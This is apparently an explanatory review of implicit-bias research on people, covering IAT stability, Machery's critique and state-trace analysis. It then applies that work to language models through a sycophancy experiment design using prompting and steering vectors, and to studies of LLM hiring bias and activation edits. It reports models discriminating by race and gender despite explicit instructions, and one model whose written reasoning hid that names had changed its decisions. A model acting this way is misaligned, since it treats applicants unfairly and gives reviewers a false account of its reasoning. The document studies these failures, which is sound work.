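An unstable score could mean that the test is noisy or that the thing it measures keeps changing. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva (2022), in *How should we think about implicit measures and their empirical "anomalies"?*, argue that for the IAT it is largely the second. They point to its high internal consistency, which means that different parts of the same test agree with each other. Internal consistency sets a ceiling on how well a test can correlate with itself later. If a test has the same internal consistency on both occasions, the standard formula is:

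correlation between sessions = internal consistency × stability of what the test measures

If a test had an internal consistency of 0.80 (an invented but realistic figure), a correlation of 0.35 between sessions would imply an underlying stability of 0.44. Noise would explain some of the instability, but most of it would come from real change in whatever the test measures.

Gawronski and his co-authors think that an indirect measure picks up whatever information is active in a person's mind, which depends on the situation. If so, scores should be more stable when the situation stays constant. They cite research by Gschwendner and others in which adding relevant background images or other context to the test raised its stability to the level expected of a lasting trait. So the IAT may measure something consistent about how a person reacts in a particular setting, even if it does not measure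 how they react in general.

### Predicting one's own score

In 2014, Adam Hahn and others asked people to predict their results before taking five IATs, each about a different pair of social groups. The participants predicted the pattern of their scores fairly well, although many people first heard of the IAT as a test that could reveal biases they did not know they had.

Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 exact replications from Canada, the United States and Germany. In all 17, participants accurately predicted the pattern of their own implicit attitude scores. The average correlation between each person's five predictions and five scores was 0.56 after a statistical correction. Accuracy was higher in laboratory studies (0.61) than in online ones (0.37), and higher among students (0.60) than among the general public (0.36).

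Goedderz and colleagues tested whether participants made their predictions just by knowing which groups tend to attract prejudice. They found that the predictions also reflected something about participants' own reactions. The 17 successful studies are impressive, but Hahn ran or closely supervised all of them. A few successes from laboratories with no connection to him would be more persuasive.

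The finding rules out only one sense of "unconscious" and does not conflict with Greenwald and Banaji's definition, which concerned the origins of an attitude. A person can know that she will react more warmly to one group than to another without knowing why, or without noticing when the reaction affects her decisions. People may also rarely pay attention to these reactions until a researcher asks them to predict them.

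Banaji's remark that people with biased IAT scores truly believe their attitude is neutral may also hold in a weaker form. Someone who expects to be slower at sorting Black faces with pleasant words can sincerely regard this slowness as a bad habit rather than as their attitude. Gawronski and Bodenhausen's theory can explain this without assuming a second, hidden attitude.

### Machery's objection and the replies

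In *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research* (2021), the philosopher Edouard Machery argued that after about thirty years of research, indirect measures had low stability and predicted behaviour poorly, and changing people's scores did not seem to change what they did. There was also no good evidence that the attitudes behind the scores were unconscious or distinct from the ones people report. Any one of these problems might be technical, but Machery thought that together they cast doubt on whether implicit bias is a valid concept at all.

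Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva concede that the mental representations behind indirect measures are not unconscious, and that no evidence shows direct and indirect measures reflect two distinct representations. They think Machery has refuted one popular account, on which the IAT cleanly measures a stable, unconscious attitude that exists alongside a conscious one. But they say several established theories never made that claim, including Fazio's and Gawronski's own, in which the same representation contributes to both kinds of measure.

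Gawronski and his co-authors dispute what Machery concludes from the weak predictions. If an indirect measure captures a passing state, it should predict behaviour poorly after a delay. In the moment, it should be best at predicting behaviour that people do not think about, while questionnaires should be best at predicting deliberate choices. Machery points out that meta-analyses have mostly failed to find this pattern. Gawronski and his co-authors answer that most of those analyses compared different studies, and that the analysts decided afterwards which behaviours counted as spontaneous. Researchers also tend to observe spontaneous behaviour only once, so the measurements are noisy. Cameron and others found the expected pattern when they looked within studies designed to compare the two kinds of behaviour.

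Machery gives those studies little weight because they were not preregistered. The reply is that most of the studies he relies on were not preregistered either. That is a fair complaint about double standards, but it does not make the evidence stronger. *Of Two Minds* also reported a clear result that fitted the theory, and registered replications did not reproduce it.

The reply is better on causation. An IAT score is itself a piece of behaviour, so there is no reason to expect it to cause other behaviour. Similarly, a fever can cause a headache and raise a thermometer reading. Bringing down the fever will help with both, but cooling the thermometer will not cure the headache. Many of the procedures that Forscher and colleagues examined may have changed only some part of test performance that had nothing to do with the behaviour.

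If this defence is right and procedures often change scores without changing the attitude, then other researchers in the field who report a changed score have not shown that they changed an attitude. And if scores depend on the situation, on several mental processes and on which of these a procedure affects, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory. The finding about context and stability is valuable because it tested a prediction of the theory that could have failed.

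Sripada accepts nearly all of Machery's complaints about measurement but denies that they bear on whether implicit attitudes exist. He compares the IAT with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word. They are much slower when the word "red" appears in green ink than when it appears in red. The effect occurs in almost everyone and is one of the most reliable in psychology, and the standard explanation is that people read words automatically and have to suppress the result. Individual Stroop scores have the same faults as individual IAT scores, but nobody takes these faults as evidence that reading isn't automatic. The scores are unstable, correlate weakly with scores on similar tasks, and predict little about a person's life.

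Sripada suggests that people in the same society may have similar automatic associations, just as English speakers all connect "doctor" with "nurse". A test can't rank people reliably on something in which they barely differ. That would explain why the race IAT produces a large average effect among white Americans even though any one person's score is so uninformative.

This is a good argument that automatic associations exist, but not that people hold two attitudes, because the single evaluation in Fazio's model also comes to mind automatically. Sripada defines an implicit attitude as an automatic association between a social concept and something good or bad, and a single attitude can meet that definition.

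### What stands, what fell and what is disputed

| Claim | After retesting |
|---|---|
| White Americans are slower, on average, when Black faces share a key with pleasant words | Stands |
| People can partly predict their own IAT results | Stands, although the original author was involved in every replication |
| Flashed words change IAT scores while ratings follow what people have read | Fell |
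| People have no conscious access to what the IAT measures | Fell |
| An IAT score is a stable measure of a person's attitude across situations | Fell |
| Changing an indirect measure changes behaviour | No good evidence for it, but few studies could have detected a small effect |
| People form attitudes from pairings they do not notice | Disputed |
| The IAT predicts discrimination better than questionnaires alone | Disputed |
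| Indirect measures are best at predicting spontaneous behaviour | Disputed |
| People store two separate attitudes to the same thing | Lost its strongest evidence, and both Machery and his main critics reject it |

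## What would show that two methods of control reach the same disposition?

Suppose a researcher wants to make a language model more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell users what they want to hear. She can write a prompt that asks for flattery, or she can add a steering vector to the model's activations. She can then measure the result through self-report, by asking the model whether it tends to give in when people disagree with it, or through behaviour, by having a user object to a correct answer and seeing whether the model abandons it.

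The model can be changed by prompting or by steering, and each change can be measured in two ways, so a full experiment needs four results, plus two from the unaltered model for comparison. The experiment with the § symbol produced only two of the four, because it measured a single behaviour. Such an experiment can show that steering works better than a particular prompt on a particular task, but not that the two methods act on different dispositions, since steering might just have a stronger effect on the same one.

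*Of Two Minds* varied both the method of influence and the way its effect was measured. Its result failed to replicate, but the design is still the right one for this question. A version for models would test whether prompts mainly change self-reports while steering mainly changes behaviour. The parallel is loose, because people still saw the flashed words in that experiment, whereas a model doesn't read a steering vector.

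### What is a disposition?

If a disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, we still need to know what makes two tendencies the same. Philosophers who write about attitudes disagree on this.

On one common view, an attitude is an inner state. Someone who believes that snow is white has a representation of that fact stored in their mind, in what philosophers sometimes call a "belief box". If sycophancy in a language model is also an inner state, it might be a position along some direction in activation space. Prompting and steering would then reach the same disposition if both changed that position, and the model's answers would only be evidence of where the position was.

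Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, rejects this view by imagining a woman called Andi. A future brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" in her belief box. But when asked how tall newborn giraffes are, she guesses three feet, and she is surprised if a zookeeper tells her the answer is six. Schwitzgebel thinks most people would deny that she believes the sentence, despite the scan. Researchers who found a highly active "sycophancy direction" in a model that never flattered anyone would be in a similar position to those reading Andi's scan.

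Schwitzgebel compares attitudes to personality traits. An extravert enjoys parties, talks a lot and takes the lead in groups, and being extraverted is just fitting this pattern well enough. In *What is an Attitude?*, Machery also treats attitudes as traits, which depend on a mixture of associations, beliefs, emotions and self-control but are not identical to any of these. He therefore denies that anyone has implicit attitudes. If a man sincerely thinks he is brave and then runs away, we say that he is wrong about himself, not that he has an implicit cowardice alongside his explicit courage.

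On the trait view, prompting and steering reach the same disposition if they produce the same pattern of responses over a wide enough range of situations, even if the internal mechanisms differ. Self-report is just one part of that pattern, so a model that flatters users and denies doing so has a single disposition that fits the usual pattern for sycophancy imperfectly.

*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* contains Schwitzgebel's best-known example of an imperfect fit. Juliet, a white philosophy professor, argues sincerely and well that all races are equally intelligent. Yet Black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is more surprised when a Black student makes a good comment than when another student does. Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that she believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't. An accurate description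 has to list the situations in which she reacts one way or the other. If he is right, two methods of control can also reach partly the same disposition.

Prompts are a problem for the trait view because it is unclear whether a model that flatters on instruction is sycophantic or merely obedient. Dispositions show in behavior only when other things are equal. In Schwitzgebel's example, a skater believes the ice is thin but doesn't warn anyone because he would enjoy watching them fall through. His silence doesn't count against his belief. A prompt has changed a disposition if we treat it as part of the system under study, but it may not have if we treat it as part of the model's situation, since the model was always disposed to flatter people when told to. Treating the prompt as part of the system is more useful for comparing methods. We can then treat the prompted model and the steered model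 as two systems and put both through the same situations.

In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, Neil Levy concludes that implicit attitudes are patchier than beliefs, because they take part in some kinds of inference and not others. He describes research in which people would pay extra for clothes that a celebrity they liked had worn, but less extra if the clothes had since been washed. A simple association can't easily explain this, because people like clean laundry. It looks more like reasoning, as if people thought washing removed something the celebrity had left on the clothes. But in another experiment, a label that read "not poison" bothered people, apparently because the process behind their reaction ignored the "not".

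Stammers thinks that ordinary beliefs can be just as patchy, and quotes an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, so he could use them in pairs without noticing that all three couldn't be true.

If a model's dispositions vary from one kind of situation to another, there may be no general answer to whether prompting and steering reach the same one. The two methods might agree when a user shares a poem but differ when a user disputes a fact. Such variation seems a sensible starting assumption for language models, because the effect of a phrasing can vary a lot from one example to the next. Under this assumption, an experiment on a single task supports a conclusion about that task only.

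### Why a double dissociation is not enough

Suppose a prompt changes what a model reports about itself but not what it does, and steering changes what it does but not what it reports. This double dissociation does not establish that the model has two separate dispositions. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can produce the same result.

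Here is an invented case in which a model has one internal level of sycophancy. Self-report responds only to levels above 5, and behaviour responds only to levels below 5:

| Condition | Level of sycophancy | Self-report | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering against sycophancy | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Unaltered model | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt for sycophancy | 7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the example, the prompt moved only self-report and steering moved only behaviour, but both acted on the same level. This was possible because they pushed in opposite directions. If both had pushed toward sycophancy, the prompt might have given 0.8 for self-report and 0.5 for behaviour, and steering 0.5 for self-report and 0.8 for behaviour. No single level could explain those results, because self-report would require a higher level under the prompt and behaviour would require a higher level under steering.

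A dissociation is also fragile because it depends on finding no effect. In the table, behaviour stays at 0.5 under the prompt. If more careful measurement gave 0.51, the two measures would have risen together, as expected if one variable drove both, whereas 0.49 would mean they had moved in opposite directions. *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool* (Dunn, Kalish and Newell, 2014) concludes that a dissociation by itself has no evidential value.

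The psychologist F. G. Ashby, their opponent in that exchange, agreed that one dissociation is weak evidence but argued that ten together could be strong evidence if a multiple-system theory had predicted them all and no single-system theory could explain them. Dunn and colleagues reply that even a hundred dissociations don't support multiple systems if each is compatible with a single variable. Their logic is right, but a theory that correctly predicts ten surprising results deserves some credit, and rival theories should have to explain those results too.

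### One variable or two

Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a "reversed association", in which two measures move in the same direction across some conditions and in opposite directions across others. State-trace analysis, which Bamber introduced in 1979, is a general way to find one. The researcher plots one measure against the other, with one point for each condition, and checks whether all the points could lie on a single rising curve.

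The method assumes that if the underlying variable goes up, neither measure goes down. The measures don't have to rise at a steady rate or at the same rate as each other. Suppose the sycophancy experiment gives these (invented) results:

| Condition | Self-report | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Mild prompt | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Strong prompt | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Steering | 0.3 | 0.5 |

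The top three rows are consistent with a single underlying variable, because self-report and behaviour both rise from the unaltered model to the mild prompt to the strong prompt. The steering row is not. Steering gives a lower self-report than the mild prompt (0.3 compared with 0.5) but a higher behaviour score (0.5 compared with 0.3), so the variable would have to be both lower and higher than under the mild prompt.

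A few points in the right order are weak evidence for a single variable. If two measures were unrelated, three points would still fall in rising order one time in six, while six points would do so only one time in 720. A researcher should therefore try several prompts and several steering strengths, and sample enough answers at each to be confident that a reversal isn't noise. Collecting this much data is much easier with a model than with human volunteers.

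The assumption that the measures never fall as the variable rises can also be wrong. Ashby objected that performance often peaks at some middle value. Bas and Novak found this kind of peak when they increased steering strength. An over-steered model could score low on self-report because it can no longer answer questions properly, which would look like evidence for a second variable.

In research on how people learn categories, Zeithamova and Maddox found that a memory task interfered with learning categories defined by a rule but had little effect on learning other categories. They took this as evidence for two learning systems. Newell, Dunn and Kalish ran a state-trace analysis and found that one variable was enough to explain the results once they excluded people who had failed to learn anything. Including those people made the results look more like two variables, but only because the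 two kinds of task had different numbers of non-learners. The equivalent precaution with a model is to use moderate steering strengths and check whether incoherent answers are more common on one measure than the other.

Points on a single curve also don't prove that there is only one variable. Dunn and colleagues illustrate this with people trying to detect a faint signal. Performance depends on how well someone can see the signal and on how ready they are to say "yes". Suppose half the trials contain a signal. One person says "yes" on 80% of the trials with a signal and 20% of those without, while another says "yes" on 90% and 30%. If a researcher measures the gap between those percentages and the overall share of correct answers, both people score 60 points and 80%, even though they differ in how readily they say "yes". The second measure can be calculated from the first, so plotting them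 against each other would produce a single curve however many variables were involved. Two questions about sycophancy that mean nearly the same thing would have this problem.

Finally, finding two variables does not establish that there are two dispositions. Dunn and colleagues stress that state-trace analysis counts variables, not "systems", a word that researchers use in many ways. In the sycophancy example, the second variable might be candour. The prompt openly asks for flattery, so the model may readily describe itself as a flatterer, while the steered model has no such instruction. Both methods could then have acted on the same sycophancy, with the prompt also affecting how the model reports it. This resembles Fazio's account, in which people with a single attitude can edit what they report. *Of Two Minds* would have passed the state-trace test if its result had held up, since ratings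 and IAT scores moved in opposite directions, but it would not have ruled out this kind of explanation.

### When the tests themselves are different

An IAT and a questionnaire differ in format as well as in whether they measure an attitude openly. The IAT measures how quickly people respond to single words or pictures, while the questionnaire has them respond to whole sentences on a rating scale. Payne, Burkley and Stokes (2008), in *Why Do Implicit and Explicit Attitude Tests Diverge?*, suspected that these differences in format, which they call poor structural fit, were one reason the two kinds of test disagree.

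Payne and colleagues built a direct and an indirect test from the same materials. In both, participants saw a photo of a Black or white man's face for a tenth of a second, then a blank screen, then a Chinese character. In the indirect test, they rated how pleasant the character was and tried to ignore the face. People's reactions to a face tend to influence how they rate the character that follows, even after a warning. In the direct test, participants rated the face and tried to ignore the character. The participants, 75 students, also completed two ordinary questionnaires about race.

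| Tests compared | Similar format? | Both direct? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One questionnaire with the other | Yes | Yes | 0.68 |
| Direct ratings with indirect ratings | Yes | No | 0.64 |
| Questionnaires with direct ratings | No | Yes | 0.25 and 0.26 |
| Questionnaires with indirect ratings | No | No | 0.25 and 0.24 |

The correlations depended on format and hardly at all on directness. Open ratings of faces correlated no more strongly with the questionnaires than ratings of characters did. Low correlations like these are typical of the field. *Biased by our imaginings*, a philosophical paper on implicit bias, cites a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.24 between the IAT and explicit attitudes.

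In a second study, with 48 students, Payne and colleagues ranked ten pairs of direct and indirect tests by similarity before looking at the correlations. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.65 and were generally higher for more similar pairs. The rank correlation between similarity and agreement was 0.90, but all ten correlations came from the same small group of students, so they were not independent.

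Using the same format for direct and indirect ratings could make them agree artificially, for instance if some people use rating scales in an unusual way. To check this, Payne and colleagues had another group rate pictures of beer and water as well as faces. Direct and indirect ratings of the same topic correlated at 0.44 for race and 0.41 for drinks, but no rating of one topic correlated significantly with any rating of the other. So the shared format alone did not produce the agreement.

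They also had to rule out that the two versions had become the same test. In Study 4, they told some students to answer honestly even if their views were not "politically correct", and warned others to be vigilant about racial bias. Direct and indirect ratings correlated at 0.71 in the first group but only 0.31 in the second. Apparently, the students warned about bias adjusted their direct ratings but could not adjust their indirect ones.

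Replications of Study 4 have had mixed results. Michelangelo Vianello repeated it in Italy in 2015 and found a difference in the same direction, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.40, but the effect was much smaller and only just significant (p = 0.045). Ebersole, Andrighetto and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, then repeated it with 1,103 people at eight universities in Italy and the United States. Pressure made no reliable difference overall, and in the American samples it had the opposite effect, with a correlation of 0.47 under low pressure and 0.58 under high pressure. Ebersole and colleagues think the instructions may not have worked as intended, perhaps because attitudes to race had become more polarized since 2006.

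The matched tests still correlated strongly in this large sample, as structural fit predicts. But neither replication tested the main claim, that matching the format raises the correlation, because Study 4 didn't include the questionnaires. The evidence for that claim still comes mostly from the original studies, which had 75 and 48 students. Without a reliable effect of pressure, it is also less clear that matched direct and indirect ratings measure different things.

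Payne and colleagues advise holding everything constant except the feature of interest. They borrowed this advice from memory research, where psychologists show people incomplete words and vary only the instructions. One group completes each word with whatever comes to mind, and the other tries to recall a word from an earlier list. If a treatment affects the two groups differently, the difference can't be due to the materials.

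### Tests that a model experiment could fail

Comparing a model's rating of its own sycophancy from 1 to 5 with how often it gives in during long conversations would repeat the mistake of comparing a questionnaire with the IAT. A better experiment would use two versions of the same dispute. In one, the model reads about a user who objects to a correct answer and reports whether it would keep or change the answer. In the other, the user objects to the model's own correct answer, and the model has to keep or change it. The researcher would run both versions with several prompts and several steering strengths, then plot how often the model gave in against how often it reported that it would. If the points from prompting and steering fell on one rising curve, one variable would be enough to explain both measures. If the steered model consistently gave in more often than a prompted model with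 the same self-report, one variable would not be enough.

The researcher should also test both methods on tasks that she did not use to write the prompt or build the vector. On the trait view this is the most important test, because a disposition is a pattern across situations. She should therefore compare the results task by task, not just on average. Suppose a prompt raises sycophancy on four new tasks by 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, while steering raises it by 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The average increase is 0.2 for both, but the prompt has the largest effect on the tasks where steering has the smallest. If the two methods had reached the same disposition, their effects should have been largest on the same tasks.

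For anyone who thinks of a disposition as an inner state, the natural test is whether the prompt moves the model's activations in the direction of the steering vector. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. With the steering vector (3, 4) and a prompt that shifts activations by (4, 3), it is:

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96

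The two fives are the lengths of the vectors. Real activations have thousands of entries, and random directions in that many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 entries, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in size, so a cosine of 0.2 would be far above chance. But only 4% of the prompt's effect on the activations (0.2 squared, measured by squared length) would lie along the steering vector. A researcher who reports only that the overlap is "significant" could be describing two methods that have very little in common.

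The overlap can also result from how the steering vector was made. If the vector came from a pair of opposite prompts, we would expect such a prompt to move activations along it. A more informative test would build the vector from texts that don't contain the prompt or anything like it, and compare the prompt's overlap with that of unrelated prompts.

Even when the overlap is large, the researcher needs a test of mediation to show that the prompt works by moving activations in that direction. Forscher and colleagues could only estimate mediation in people by multiplying correlations, because nobody can reset a person's implicit attitude and leave everything else alone. A researcher can come close to doing this with a model. Suppose that a prompt raises the rate of giving in from 0.1 to 0.6. The researcher keeps the prompt but resets the activations along the steering direction to their values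 without the prompt. If the rate falls to 0.2, that direction accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 increase, or 80%. If it stays at 0.6, the prompt can work without that direction. Repeating the test with self-report would show whether the prompt changes the model's reports and its behavior through the same direction.

These tests can conflict. A prompt and a steering vector might produce the same behaviour on every new task, even though the mediation test shows that the prompt's effect doesn't depend on the vector's direction. The two methods would then have reached different dispositions on the inner-state view, but the same disposition by different routes on the trait view, much as two people can both be generous, one from sympathy and the other from duty. More data would not settle whether the dispositions are the same, so researchers should decide in advance which kind of sameness they are claiming.

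All the steering tests need a comparison with random directions, because any large change to a model's activations can disturb its behaviour and make it abandon correct answers for reasons unrelated to pleasing anyone. In the worked example, steering raised the rate of giving in from 0.1 to 0.5. If random vectors of the same length raised it to 0.4, disturbance alone could account for three quarters of the increase. The mediation test needs the same check. With the prompt in place, resetting the activations along random directions should leave the rate of giving in at about 0.6.

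## Why can a request for fair decisions fail where an internal edit succeeds?

Karvonen and Marks told language models not to discriminate when choosing which job applicants to interview. The instructions seemed to work in a simple test but failed in a more realistic one, where the models favoured Black and female applicants. Editing the models' activations removed most of this bias.

The instructions asked the models to ignore race and gender, while the edit removed information about them. That difference may matter more than whether a researcher uses text or activations, so the edit's success does not necessarily show that it reached a bias that words could not.

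### The hiring experiment

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real IT résumés, gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked the model whether to interview the applicant. Since the qualifications were identical, a consistent gap in interview rates had to come from the names and pronouns.

Every prompt included one of four instructions:

1. A reminder that discrimination is illegal.
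2. A plea to avoid discriminating either against historically disadvantaged groups or in their favour.
3. Advice to check for hidden assumptions, such as unnecessary requirements that might exclude some groups.
4. A long statement about fairness, which warned that a language model might favour one group even with good intentions.

When the prompt contained little besides the résumé, the average gaps were small. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from a public careers page. This table gives the interview rate for Black applicants minus the rate for white applicants, in percentage points, when the employer was Meta:

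| Instruction | Mistral Small 24B | Gemma-3 12B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal reminder | 14.4 | 12.6 | 6.2 | 11.3 | 1.3 |
| 2. No discrimination either way | 4.1 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 3. Hidden assumptions | 14.9 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| 4. Long statement | 13.0 | 11.5 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 8.3 |

No instruction was best for every model. With the legal reminder, GPT-4o had its smallest gap and Mistral nearly its largest. The second instruction was by far the best for Mistral, but with it Gemini still favoured Black applicants by 10.8 points, which the prompt expressly forbade. Some of this variation is probably noise, because each rate comes from fewer than 250 decisions.

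The gaps were about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity language from the Meta careers page text they used in the prompt, which might have encouraged the models to favour minority applicants. The gaps also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir. In the commercial models, asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision largely closed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

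The models' reasoning did not reveal that race or gender affected their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her transferable government IT experience. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly citing his lack of experience at modern technology companies.

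Every prompt in the experiment contained an anti-bias instruction, so we don't know how the models would have behaved without one. The instructions may have reduced a larger bias, or they may have drawn attention to race and made the bias worse. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models without any such instruction, using 24,024 pairs of applicants per model. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. The models from 2024 onward either favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, or showed no significant gap, as with GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026. So newer models can favour Black applicants without any prompting about fairness. But these gaps are much smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found, so the instructions may have contributed to the larger gaps, along with the company details.

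### How the edit works

Karvonen and Marks used a version of the midpoint edit, which moves activations to a neutral position along a chosen direction. They followed four steps to build a separate edit for race and for gender at each layer of the model.

First, they ran the model on short, artificial scenarios about people of different races and genders, and averaged the activations for each group. Suppose a model's activations have only two entries, and the average is (8, 5) for white people and (2, 1) for Black people.

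Second, they subtracted one average from the other, which gives (6, 4), and divided each entry by its standard deviation. This division, which statisticians call "whitening" (the term is unrelated to race), gives less weight to entries that vary a lot between texts. If the standard deviations are 2 and 1, the result is (3, 4). Scaling this to length 1 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

Third, they found the midpoint between the groups. The two averages lie at 8.8 and 2.0 along this direction, so the midpoint is 5.4.

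Fourth, they moved the model's activations to that midpoint at every token and layer as it processed each résumé. For example, an activation of (5, 6) becomes (3.56, 4.08).

Afterwards, an activation's position along the direction reveals nothing about the applicant's race, though other directions might still carry some of the information.

### How well it worked

Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four open models, because the other models' developers don't give outsiders access to the activations. After the edit, the gaps averaged over the four instructions were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. With the Meta description, Mistral went from favouring Black applicants by 11.6 points to favouring white applicants by 0.6.

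The averages make the edit look slightly better than it was, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Under individual instructions, Mistral's results ranged from 3.2 points in favour of white applicants to 1.8 in favour of Black ones. The largest single gap after the edit was 5.4 points in favour of women, in Gemma-3 12B, up from 3.6 under the same instruction before the edit. Even so, the improvement on race was large and appeared in all four models.

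The edit also worked when Karvonen and Marks replaced the names on the résumés with membership of a college alumni network, from either historically Black colleges (Howard and Morehouse) or mostly white ones (Georgetown and Emory). Under the third instruction, Mistral favoured graduates of the Black colleges by 13.1 points. With the edit, it favoured graduates of the mostly white colleges by 1.4 points. Since the artificial scenarios had nothing to do with these colleges, this is good evidence that the direction captures race more generally.

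The edit's side effects were mostly small. Three of the models lost about a point or less on the MMLU exam questions, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points. Gemma also became more lenient. Before the edit, it accepted about 48% of white applicants and 59% of Black applicants, and afterwards it accepted 67% of both. If the edit had only removed the effect of race, we would expect a rate between the two original rates. Repeating the edit along random directions would show how much of this change came from disturbing the model.

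### Ignoring a name or deleting it

The edited models still had one of the anti-bias instructions in their prompts, so the experiment compared an instruction alone with an instruction plus an edit. The edit did something none of the instructions were meant to do, and its closest equivalent in text would be deleting the name from the résumé.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested both telling models to ignore gender and removing the candidate's name. They converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format, paired each with 12 female and 12 male names, and had five models score the candidates from 1 to 10. Female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The researchers then told the models to disregard the name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. This request was more direct than any of Karvonen and Marks's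 four, but it did not meaningfully reduce the gap overall. The gap shrank somewhat in GPT-4o and Gemini and grew in Llama 3.3 70B. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the gap.

| | Through text | Through activations |
|---|---|---|
| Push the model to be fair | Instructions left substantial gaps (Karvonen and Marks) or made little difference (Hoffstedde and colleagues) | Neither team tried this |
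| Take the information away | Deleting the name removed nearly all of the gap (Hoffstedde and colleagues) | The midpoint edit removed most of the gap (Karvonen and Marks) |

On this evidence, removing information about the applicant's race and gender works in either the text or the activations. To complete the comparison, someone would have to build a steering vector for impartiality and add it without removing that information. If that vector also failed, we could learn little from the hiring results about how prompting and steering differ in general.

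Ignoring a name is understandably harder than not being given one. To follow the instruction perfectly, a model has to cancel the name's influence and give the answer it would have given without the name. The models' written reasoning shows no sign that they had identified any such influence.

The midpoint edit still has a practical advantage over deletion, because a résumé contains other clues to a candidate's ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 4,000 variants of anonymized résumés from Singapore and found that a model could infer ethnicity from the listed languages alone, and that hobbies and activities helped it infer gender. An employer can't delete all these clues without losing relevant qualifications. The edit removed most of the effect of college affiliation while leaving the college on the résumé.

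These studies have not ruled out a better instruction. Together they tried five, four of them in Karvonen and Marks. One of those four left Mistral with less than a third of the gap that remained with each of the other three. But an employer would need an instruction that works for every job description and every model, and the results so far are discouraging.

### Bias in word associations

Other researchers have looked for hidden bias in models by adapting the Implicit Association Test (IAT). The most widely used version comes from *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A model receives a list of words and has to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each word. Half of the words might concern home and the other half work.

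The score is the share of Julia's words that concern home, plus the share of Ben's words that concern work, minus 1. Suppose there are seven words of each kind. If Julia gets five home words and one work word, Ben gets the other two home words and six work words. The score is then 5/6 + 6/8 − 1 = 0.58. A completely stereotypical answer scores 1, an even split scores 0, and a completely reversed one scores −1.

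Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found bias on 19 of them. GPT-4 looked nearly unbiased on ordinary tests. In one well-known benchmark, it correctly answered that it had too little information on 98% of the ambiguous questions. But when it had to label words "black" or "white", it labeled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant ones "black".

In one decision task, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive position and the other for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job.

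### Adding race instead of removing it

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, investigated why models that reject stereotypes when asked about them still produce stereotypical associations. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B, trained only to predict text, with the aligned version, trained further to be helpful and harmless. They wrote 9,232 prompts in two matched forms. An explicit prompt might ask how much the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver", while the matching implicit prompt would ask it to pair "black" and "white" with "revolver" and "wallet".

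| | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment training reduced bias on the explicit prompts and increased it on the implicit ones. No single variable that raises both measures could produce this pattern, so at first it looks like good evidence for a hidden racial attitude alongside the stated one.

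Sun and colleagues suggest instead that the aligned model treats "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts as colours. To test this, they inserted the activations for these words from a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, into a question that asked whether a blank referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned model shifted the answer toward colour, almost exactly as much as when the original prompt said outright that it was about colours. Activations from typically Black and white names shifted the answer strongly toward race. The base model showed no strong preference in either case.

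Sun and colleagues then made race more prominent inside the aligned 8B model. They recorded its activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white", and substituted these for its activations in the implicit prompts. Biased responses fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The substitution worked best in early layers and did little or nothing after layer 18. Fine-tuning the model to treat the words as racial terms reduced biased responses further, to 42.4%. They think alignment training taught the model to avoid racial stereotypes, but that this only has an effect when the model represents race.

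The experiment is good evidence about how the model interpreted two ambiguous words, but weaker evidence about racial bias. If the model interpreted "black" as a colour, then pairing it with "guilty" or "revolver" need not reflect any association with Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. This is a reasonable standard for judging output, since readers may well interpret it that way, but it doesn't show what caused the output.

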